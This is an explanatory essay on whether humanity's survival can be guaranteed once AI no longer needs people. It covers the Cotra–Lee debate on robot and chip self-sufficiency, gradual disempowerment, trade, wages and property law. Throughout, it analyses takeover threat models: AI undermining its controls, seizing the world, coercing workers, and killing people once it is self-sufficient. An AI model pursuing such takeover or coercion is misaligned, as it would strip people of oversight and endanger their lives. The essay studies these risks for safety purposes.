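# Can Humanity's Survival Be Guaranteed Once AI No Longer Needs People, and Would Settling Other Stars Help?

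## What would count as a guarantee of survival?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a long chain of human work. Miners dig the quartz that becomes silicon wafers, factory staff etch the wafers into chips, builders put up the data centres, and engineers and line crews keep the electricity on. If every person died tomorrow, today's AI systems would stop once the power plants and machines they depend on ran down or broke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a January 2026 issue of her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described what it would take for AI to no longer need people. AI systems, together with the robots and industry they run on, would have to be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after the last human died. She calls this a self-sufficient AI population.

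If AI systems no longer needed people to keep them running, would anything else protect people, and could anyone guarantee that it would? One proposed safeguard is to spread to other planets and stars, so that a disaster on Earth, or around any one star, would leave communities alive elsewhere. Whether this or any other safeguard amounts to a guarantee depends a good deal on what "guarantee" means, since the word can refer to a mathematical proof or a product warranty. It also depends on who is supposed to survive, and in what condition.

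### AI's dependence on people, and people's dependence on AI

AI systems depend on people, who increasingly depend on AI systems in return. One dependence can end while the other grows, and the same decisions can cause both changes.

Suppose a city's power company buys an AI system to forecast demand. The forecasts are good, so the company lets the system choose which power stations to run, and some years later lets it direct robots that replace cables and rebuild transformers. The company doesn't replace its human controllers when they retire, and the local college closes its course for line workers because nobody enrols. At first, the AI system needed the line workers because its data centre drew power from the grid they repaired, while the city could have gone back to its old forecasting methods within a week. By the end, the system no longer needs line workers, but the city cannot do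 without the system because its water pumps, hospitals and cold stores depend on a grid that no living person knows how to repair.

One automated grid would not make AI self-sufficient, because the chips would still wear out and somebody would have to make new ones. Cotra also points out that self-sufficiency takes more than ability. An AI system might be capable of running power plants while people still built and maintained them by hand. If those people all died suddenly, the system could struggle to produce robots before the grid failed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether self-sufficiency is nearly here or may never come.

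AI could need people and still be in charge of them, as a mine owner needs miners but gives them orders. Cotra thinks it is plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people's dependence on AI might grow through delegation. Each handover of a decision may be reasonable, because the automated system is cheaper or more reliable, yet together the handovers may weaken the institutions through which people could object or change course. They add that delegation alone does not show that people have lost their influence. In the imagined city, people could still take back the grid if the company and the council kept trained crews in reserve, the right to replace the system and a regulator with the power to rewrite the terms.

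### Who has to survive

The simplest meaning of "humanity" is the species *Homo sapiens*, which ends when its last member dies. Many philosophers who write about extinction mean something else. Nick Bostrom, whose papers shaped much of the field, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He holds that if people altered themselves so much that they no longer belonged to the same species, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, wants the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

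Whether humanity survives in a given future can depend on which of these definitions we use. Suppose that a thousand years from now no human body is left alive, but ten billion "uploads" live in computers around a dozen stars. An upload is a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's computations. If the transfer works, the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness are preserved. In this future humanity has survived by Bostrom's definition, but not if "humanity" means the biological species.

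Émile Torres, a critic of Bostrom's school of thought, distinguishes several kinds of extinction in an essay for Salon (2023). Terminal extinction occurs when the species dies out for ever. Final extinction occurs when the species dies out for ever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs when successors exist but lack something that matters. The thousand-year future above involves terminal extinction without final extinction. Whether it involves normative extinction depends on what the uploads are like. If the transfer had preserved everything except consciousness, most people would probably say that something essential had been lost.

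In *‘Humanity’* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examines the reasons behind these definitions. If what matters about humanity is what humans can do (reason, make art, discover things, flourish), then a machine that does all of it equally well is as good a bearer of humanity as a person, and nothing that matters would be lost if such machines replaced the species. Some writers accept this. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than humans, people ought to engineer their own extinction to free resources for them. If "humanity" can include machines, a guarantee that it will survive would be little comfort to people living under that policy.

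Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She accepts that she needs to explain why the bodies matter, and suggests an explanation that draws on Bernard Williams. Whether humans or robots write symphonies can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from a cosmic point of view. On her definition, a future of intelligent machines without humans is no better than extinction.

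I do not think that any survey of usage could settle this dispute, because it concerns what people value.

The practical course is to define extinction as the death of all humans, and to say when a claim of survival depends on altered descendants or digital minds. The definition matters for settling other stars because a colony of uploads would give humanity a second home under Bostrom's definition but not under Finneron-Burns's.

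### Survival, control and a good life

Even if everyone agreed on who has to survive, they might want more than survival. Sienicki and Sienicki separate biological survival from the capacity to sustain a civilisation and from meaningful influence over the future, though people often bundle the three together. People could be numerous, healthy and rich and still be disempowered, meaning that they had permanently lost their influence over the future. They might keep formal authority after losing real influence, as when a city council keeps voting on an electricity policy it has no means to carry out.

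People can also survive the loss of a system they depend on. A failure of the grid would be a disaster for the imagined city, but some of its people would live through it, and people elsewhere with wells and gardens might hardly depend on the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that worldwide disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors.

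People could also lose control of AI without an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists several routes to loss of control. AI systems might undermine the controls on them in pursuit of their own goals, people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people had little left to decide.

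Finneron-Burns describes futures in which the species continues but most people would feel that the point of survival had been lost. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild a population. In another, people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and with it language, art and science. In a third, every human life is miserable. A guarantee against extinction alone could hold in all three, at least for a time, so it would not ensure a good life.

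Many hopes for something better rest on alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common definition of alignment as making an AI system's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It notes that much current research works only on behaviour, since scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. The target of alignment also varies. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in distinguishing a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. An AI system could match one of these and miss another, such as by following an instruction that harms the interests of the person who gave it.

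### Four strengths of guarantee

The strongest sense of "guarantee" is logical certainty. For example, any group of 367 people must include at least two who share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 days. Humanity's survival would be certain in this way only if no course of events consistent with the stated assumptions could include extinction, and those assumptions were true.

A weaker guarantee would offer indefinite survival, meaning a chance above zero of surviving for ever. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) seek this kind of survival through keeping copies in *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies*. For example, a gambler starts with one pound and bets a pound on each toss of a coin that favours him, winning 60 per cent of the time, against a bank that never runs out of money. He has one chance in three of never going broke, even if the game has no end, because an early run of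 wins can build a reserve so large that later losses never use it up. But he also has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything on the first toss, so a chance of lasting for ever can exist alongside grave danger in the near term.

People who worry about the coming century may care more about a limit on the hazard rate, which is the chance that humanity goes extinct in a given period if it has survived until then. This excludes the danger of earlier periods. An engineer gives this sort of guarantee when she certifies that a dam still standing at the start of any year has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing that year.

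Over a century, that dam has less than a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. If the hazard stayed at the limit for 10,000 years, however, the dam would have only about a 37 per cent chance of still standing, and that chance would keep shrinking towards zero. So a low hazard rate does not imply a chance of surviving for ever. The gambler, conversely, can have a chance of playing for ever even though his next toss is risky. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without the period it covers and the assumptions behind it. Even then, an event that careful people judged unlikely can still happen.

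Calculations of this kind go wrong most easily when several safeguards share a weakness. A common-mode risk is a danger that strikes all settlements or copies together, so having more of them gives no protection. If a hospital's two generators each fail independently on one night in 100, both will fail on one night in 10,000. But if both are in a basement that floods on one night in 100, the hospital will lose both at least that often. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same concern about institutions that all rely on the same AI models or infrastructure.

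The last kind of guarantee is a promise backed by an institution. A government that insures bank deposits promises to repay savers, up to some limit, if their bank fails. Savers rely on this promise because the government can raise taxes and the courts can enforce claims, even though few savers could say how likely their bank is to fail. A treaty that reserved enough land and energy to keep every person alive would be a similar promise. But deposit insurance pays out after a bank fails, and nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction, so the institution behind the treaty would have to prevent the loss.

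A guarantee would also have to last. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, is very likely to persist for a very long time. Either a ban on killing people or a tyranny could be locked in. Even a locked-in protection could fail, because lock-in makes it very likely to persist but not certain.

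## When could AI systems keep going without people?

AI's need for people can protect humanity only until AI systems can keep going without them. Cotra's milestone for this is a self-sufficient AI population. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also end their own existence. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, thinks fifty years is a better guess.

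### What would have to run unattended

The first requirement is electricity, since AI chips can't run without it. Somebody or something would have to keep the power stations running, mend the lines and look after the data centres. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares this to the way a living body constantly repairs itself. With hardware like today's, AI systems would need large numbers of robots to do this work, which would include replacing worn-out equipment as well as repairing it.

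Her definition also requires the population to grow, so upkeep alone would not meet it. For a while, AI systems could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their code more efficient or by distilling themselves into smaller models. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to build new power stations and do everything that people now do between the quartz mine and the finished data centre, including running chipmaking lithography machines. Globaia, which publishes an online atlas of AI's physical supply chain, counts 109 stages across 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. If robots could run every stage but one, chip production might still eventually stop.

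Growth would also use up the easily accessible supplies, so AI systems would repeatedly have to find new sources of energy and raw materials. They would have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know today. An AI population that lasted thirty years on stockpiled parts and then stopped would fail her test.

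Cotra's test depends on whether AI is deployed as well as on what it can do. She regards this as an advantage because the test can reveal disagreements that a test of ability alone would hide. For example, two people might agree that AI will be able to run a power station by 2032, but one expects the owners to hand it over at once and the other expects them to keep their human crews for decades.

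Cotra expects a quick handover to AI because AI companies, chip makers and their equipment suppliers would race to automate to produce more, faster and at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If a supplier lagged, an AI company could take over that part of the work itself. She also expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs along the supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

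### The forecasts

Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years. In their debate, Lee gave this less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines have repeatedly taken longer to spread than he expected. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has working technology but will still need years to build enough cars and win regulators' approval.

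Cotra can explain part of Waymo's history. She thinks driverless cars mostly lacked good enough software, and she expects AI in general to become much more intelligent. Starship is harder for her to explain because, as far as Lee knows, it did not need any major breakthrough.

Hiroshi Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) gives a later date than Cotra's, concluding that AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent without human help. With help from ChatGPT, Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, such as self-repair and self-replication. He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each one from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly over a century), with different amounts of human help. In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help fell. In the other, a second run with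 Gemini, the order reversed, and AI working alone in space had the easiest task. The study gives Lee little support because its answer can reverse when the same model repeats the exercise, and Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions too much.

### Hands, brains and repairs

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but most are not very useful. Cotra suspects that their brains are a larger problem than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could use bodies that already exist.

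Lee thinks robots' bodies fall short as well. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. A robot that can dance may still crush a ripe tomato, because picking one up takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a related argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she understands it, engineers do not yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. She also gave the usual reply that driverless cars make up for poor vision with radar and lasers, and robot hands might do the same for poor touch in a similar way.

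Some evidence supports that reply. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives the example of Physical Intelligence, a company that has achieved high-precision work with simple grippers. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

That makes his other complaint, about repairs, more important. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. No company would want a robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

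Without people, AI systems would be limited by labour rather than money. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and other robots spend 20 hours fixing it, including mining the metal and making the parts. That leaves 80 hours for everything else. If each repair took 120 hours, the fleet would shrink no matter how many robots it started with.

Robot makers publish figures that bear on this only indirectly. AGIBOT (2026), a Shanghai company, claims that its robots can complete an assembly task for a car-parts maker in as little as 12.97 seconds, with a success rate above 99 per cent. At that speed, a 1 per cent failure rate would still produce almost three failures an hour, and a person would have to deal with any that the robot could not. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, according to International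 Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. Even if a single robot did all the work, it was running for less than a sixth of the time. These robots did real factory jobs, but success rates and parts loaded do not measure how long a robot lasts or how much labour it takes to mend one, so Lee's objection about repairs still stands.

### From thousands of robots to millions

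Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year, they should simply extend the trend until there were enough robots. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he doubts that today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of such a trend. He would allow 10 to 20 years after a good prototype exists to reach 100 million or a billion robots.

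Output of humanoid robots is growing fast. Denain and Rivière, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 for China alone, though the body did not disclose how it counted. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

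Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoid robots to be shipped in 2026. If output doubled every year from there and no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, around Cotra's ten-year date. The firm expects slower growth of about 70 per cent a year, to 500,000 shipments in 2030. If that rate somehow continued, the total would pass 100 million in 2039 and a billion in 2043. Both dates fall within the 20 years to which Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance, so the time needed to scale up production cannot by itself justify his forecast.

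The rate might not continue. Denain and Rivière warn that humanoid production started from a tiny base and that most buyers have wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, a much older product, now takes about eight years to double. Parts also limit production. Each humanoid needs dozens of precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement, and the world makes enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

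These estimates assume that people run the expansion. Producing 10 million humanoids a year might take 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building other robots, which could make later growth much faster. Self-sufficiency would require this, because a fleet that depends on human factory workers for replacements would eventually wear out without them.

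Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments that nearly quadruple in a year should therefore make him less confident, but only somewhat, because relatively few of the robots do economically valuable work (An ninh Thủ đô) and leading manufacturers are still using them on trial factory lines (廖).

### Chip plants and the last 1 per cent

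Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI systems that had read every manual could be in the same position as the rest of humanity.

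Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. AI can only learn from the Taiwanese workers while they are still there, however. Cotra also argues that future systems may be good enough at learning to start badly and improve by trial and error. This could work even after everyone had died, provided the power stayed on and the spare chips lasted until the systems had worked out how to make new ones.

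Collier suggested that the profit motive for automation is much clearer in chip plants than in lunch deliveries. Lee was not sure, because he expected that machines already did most of the routine work, with people on hand to fix them. Cotra replied that the benefit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained people makes it hard to expand production elsewhere. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought the shortage might be one of unwritten expertise, which would be the hardest thing for AI to acquire.

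Neither Lee nor Cotra had the data to settle this. Lee said he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Cotra wants somebody to find out how automated TSMC's plants are and to map what people and robots each do along the whole supply chain. Until that work is done, this part of her forecast rests on an argument about incentives.

Lee expects automation to stop short of replacing everyone, even where it is profitable. For most tasks, a specialised machine that does 95 to 99 per cent of the work, with a person doing the rest, will be cheaper than a humanoid that does everything. People might still unload driverless lorries, climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. These jobs are also spread across many places. If a thousand mines each needed a person for half a minute a day, the work would add up to about one shift, but someone would have to be near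 every mine.

Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will handle these remaining tasks. She compares them with software. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI later learned to write essays, answer questions and write code at about the same time, because companies trained it on a very broad range of material. Physical work could follow the same pattern. The factory jobs humanoids do today (loading, sorting and assembly) are repetitive, so success at them is poor evidence that they can do the awkward tasks Lee has in mind.

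### Could AI do without robots?

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. A superintelligent system in a data centre might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She speculates that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria, reproduce within hours and build themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. It would then not need TSMC to make chips or people to maintain telephone lines.

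Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that people have built airliners but still cannot build a machine with a bird's efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Living tissue can also do things that steel and plastic cannot, such as heal a cut.

The existence of bacteria proves that small machines can copy themselves from common materials, but not that such machines could run anything like a modern AI system, or that a very intelligent designer could quickly work out how to make them do so. Cotra says she finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Someone who shares her view of superintelligence could therefore accept everything Lee says about elbows and gearboxes and still expect AI systems to be able to keep going without people soon.

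### AI research without the researchers

AI companies have made much faster progress in automating their own research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

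Claude has also carried out research. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, a team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Claude's judgement about smaller steps may be improving. Anthropic asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had led a working session off course. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. But a separate Claude judged the answers, and Anthropic had picked moments when the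 human could have chosen better.

An AI system that can design and train its own successor is not physically self-sufficient if people still make its chips and supply its electricity. It would stop if the grid failed. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and the growth of the grid among the things that might limit AI progress.

In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power stations and everything else that AI needs. For each, she asks how much would still get done if people stopped working. AI reaches what she calls adequacy if any work would still get done. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people, and supremacy when the work would go faster without people. Modern farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle without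 people.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that, then supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mainly depend on making enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places.

Lee's objections apply to that last step. Yamakawa similarly observes that faster computers speed up software research but do not directly speed up physical experiments. An AI system might design a better robot elbow joint in an afternoon, then have to run hundreds of them for months to learn whether they last. Anthropic's figures make Cotra's view of robot brains more plausible, but they are not evidence that a robot fleet could maintain itself.

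### How many people does AI still need?

The number of people AI depends on could fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute this. Cotra would like somebody to work out the real number and track it over time.

AI systems could get by with less-skilled workers before they could get by with fewer workers. Cotra imagines untrained workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing whatever an AI system tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also places a period of AI-directed human labour before fully autonomous robot factories, because directing people requires advances only in AI's cognitive abilities.

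Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could keep an AI civilisation going with only thousands of people to do the work the robots cannot. Lee does not, because that work is spread across so many different places. He thinks it could take millions of people, or tens or hundreds of millions.

A lot depends on which of them is right. Tens of millions of workers need farmers, doctors and schools for their children, so an AI system that relied on them would have to keep much of the human economy going, and it could hardly recruit them in secret. A few thousand people would fit in a small town. Cotra worries that if so few were enough, AI systems could get by with people they had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Everyone else would lose whatever safety came from being needed, even though the AI systems were not yet self-sufficient.

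## What would protect people once AI no longer needs them?

An AI system that needs people has a selfish reason not to kill them all. Once it no longer needs them, people would have to rely on other protections, such as trade, legal rights or the ability to retaliate. Today, these protect people from strangers who don't care about them. But strangers also need one another, so it is hard to tell how well the same protections would work against an AI that needed nobody.

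### What being needed is worth

AI Impacts, a research group, argues in a blog post that an AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would probably also destroy itself, since the chips in its data centres last only about five to seven years. A system with long-term goals would need to survive to pursue them, so it would first have to make sure that it could run the whole supply chain, and it could only be confident of that by practising. Because nobody can run a chip factory in secret, people would find this practice much easier to spot than a lie about the system's goals.

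The post concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, just as some murderers don't, though such an AI would also have less reason to seize the world. A bigger problem with the argument is that the practice might not alarm anyone. If Cotra is right that companies will automate chip plants and power stations to make money, they will run the test themselves and report the results to shareholders.

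People whom AI needs can also refuse to work. In the imagined city, the line crews could at first have stopped the system by staying home. They would not have needed weapons or any understanding of AI, but they would have had to stick together and be hard to replace.

Dependence protects only as many people as AI depends on. If AI depended on ten million workers (Cotra and Lee disagree widely about the number), it would have a reason to spare them and the people who support them, but no such reason to spare the billions of others. The workers could insist that everyone be fed, as a union might strike on behalf of pensioners, but they could also accept a generous offer to drop that demand.

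*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) compares the relationship between humans and AI to biological symbiosis. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary. The paper also makes the point mathematically, with an AI's gains from trading with people falling to zero as its dependence on them ends.

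As long as AI needs a large and varied human workforce, that need could therefore keep one part of the hazard rate, the chance that AI deliberately kills everyone, below a low limit. It cannot ensure indefinite survival, because the need will eventually end, even if nobody knows when.

### Governments and companies that can do without people

People could become less safe even if no AI system turns on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them, and that people rarely notice how much depends on this need because it has always existed.

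Their example is buying a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas who have never met the customer help provide it because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because she has a job. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI did the work instead, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and producers would serve whoever received it.

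Governments need people to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to give their subjects more of a say. A state that wants skilled workers has to run schools. A ruler who wants an army cannot treat soldiers' families too badly, since soldiers may refuse orders or join a coup. "Rentier states", which live on oil money or similar income, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. If its police and soldiers were also machines, it would not have to worry about a mutiny either.

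All of this can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes people less useful and speeds up the switch to AI. Governments that would rather go slowly fear falling behind rivals that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could stop at relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. It could also go further if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if the economy stopped maintaining the supply chains people depend on because other uses paid better. People would then struggle to meet basic needs in what looked like a booming economy, and their gradual loss of influence might end in extinction.

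Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop AI from replacing them even if they notice it happening, because the companies that profit can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, nobody need go hungry, but everyone would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

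This reply shows that the process would be hard to stop, not that people would fail to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A gradual process takes years, during which elections, strikes, recessions or bans could interrupt it. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only once people have no realistic way to regain their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI, much as a railway passenger can reach her destination without driving the train.

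The comparison with oil states also supports a milder conclusion than extinction. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have limited political power, but their governments give them free health care and generous benefits. Their situation looks like relative disempowerment. But their human rulers have relatives and friends among the citizens, and an automated government might lack such ties.

The strongest guarantee available to people once AI no longer needs them is a promise backed by an institution, like a constitution, a state pension or a right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that institutions would keep such promises to people they no longer needed.

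### Trade

The standard economic reason for thinking that the weak will always have something to sell to the strong is comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour a robot can make 100 chips or clean 100 server racks, while a person can make 1 chip or clean 10 racks. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up one chip for each rack it cleans, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. So the AI system that runs the robot offers the person half a chip per rack. In an hour she earns 5 chips instead of making 1, and the AI system gets 10 clean racks for 5 chips instead of giving up 10.

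Both sides gain, but the principle doesn't determine what her chips will buy. The AI system will never pay more than one chip per rack, because its robot can do the job for that. So she can earn at most 80 chips in an eight-hour day. If a day's food costs 20 chips, she does well. If AI systems want the farmland for something else and push the price of that food to 200 chips, she starves, even though she still has a comparative advantage in cleaning racks. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

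Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why wages might go that way. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can do any job a person can.) The argument uses a standard model of an economy:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

Suppose output is Y = A L^a K^b W^c, where A is technology, L is labour, K is machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker. AI systems that can do any job count as extra labour. If they multiply L and K by the same factor while land stays fixed, the wage is divided by that factor raised to the power c. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in L and K cuts wages roughly in half, unless better technology makes up for it.

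Technology might make up for that loss for a while, since it would only have to double output, and AI researchers could speed up invention. But technology cannot improve for ever. At just 1 per cent a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slowed down, the shortage of land would outweigh the gains from technology.

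Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below what people needed to live, workers died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. The species survived despite these deaths. If AI systems can fill every vacancy, wages need not recover, and could fall to whatever it costs to run an AI system. Epoch AI puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125, but these figures are one author's guesses rather than results from the model.

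Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about trade, because they think a lot depends on what AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might hire people to look after its machines, since people do not need advanced chips to live. It could pay them in energy or vaccines, which it has to spare. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to take the power stations and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI might be less of a threat, because it could build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage. But it might also find uses for all the energy the reactors produced.

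The conflict over energy could be large because land can supply far more power through solar panels than through food crops. If feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland, and sunlight delivers an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night, solar panels that convert 20 per cent of it would produce 2,000 × 200 × 0.2 = 80,000 watts of electricity on that land, before allowing for gaps between panels and other losses. The food a person eats supplies only about 100 watts.

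A field that feeds one person could instead produce about $17,500 worth of solar electricity a year at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, before the cost of the panels, even if gaps and losses took half the output. Anyone who wanted to grow wheat there would have to outbid the solar company.

AI systems would have little reason to cover cropland with solar panels while there were deserts left to cover. Panels on enough cropland to feed eight billion people would produce 640 terawatts, roughly thirty times as much power as the whole world now uses from all sources. Power use would reach that level after only about five doublings, and an economy run by robots might double quickly. But people might also come to need much less land. If industry learned to turn electricity into food with 5 per cent efficiency, feeding a person would take 2 kilowatts, compared with the 80 kilowatts that panels could produce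 on the cropland that feeds her now.

She would still have to pay for the 2 kilowatts. If her wages did not cover the bill, she would need money from property or the government, and whether she got it would depend on the law. Trade alone does not reach any of the four strengths of guarantee, because nobody can promise what the price will be.

### Would AI systems obey property law?

People who cannot earn a living today often live on what they own. The economist Robin Hanson thinks humanity could do the same. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. She would want low prices and inhabitants who left her property alone, and would not worry much about whether they shared her values. Hanson thinks robots would have a reason to leave people's property alone if the law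 protecting it also kept the peace among the robots.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a follow-up on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why people of working age do not simply rob the retired. They could easily do so if they all acted together, but this would be hard to organise, and if it worked, everyone would have to wonder which group would be next. The retired also have friends and business partners who would warn them and take their side. Hanson sees no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people to exterminate everyone over 100, as long as robots gain power gradually and peacefully and stay well integrated into society.

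This would protect farmland owners, who could refuse to sell their land or could live on the $17,500. Most people own no farmland, so they would need other assets or a public income that the law protected just as firmly.

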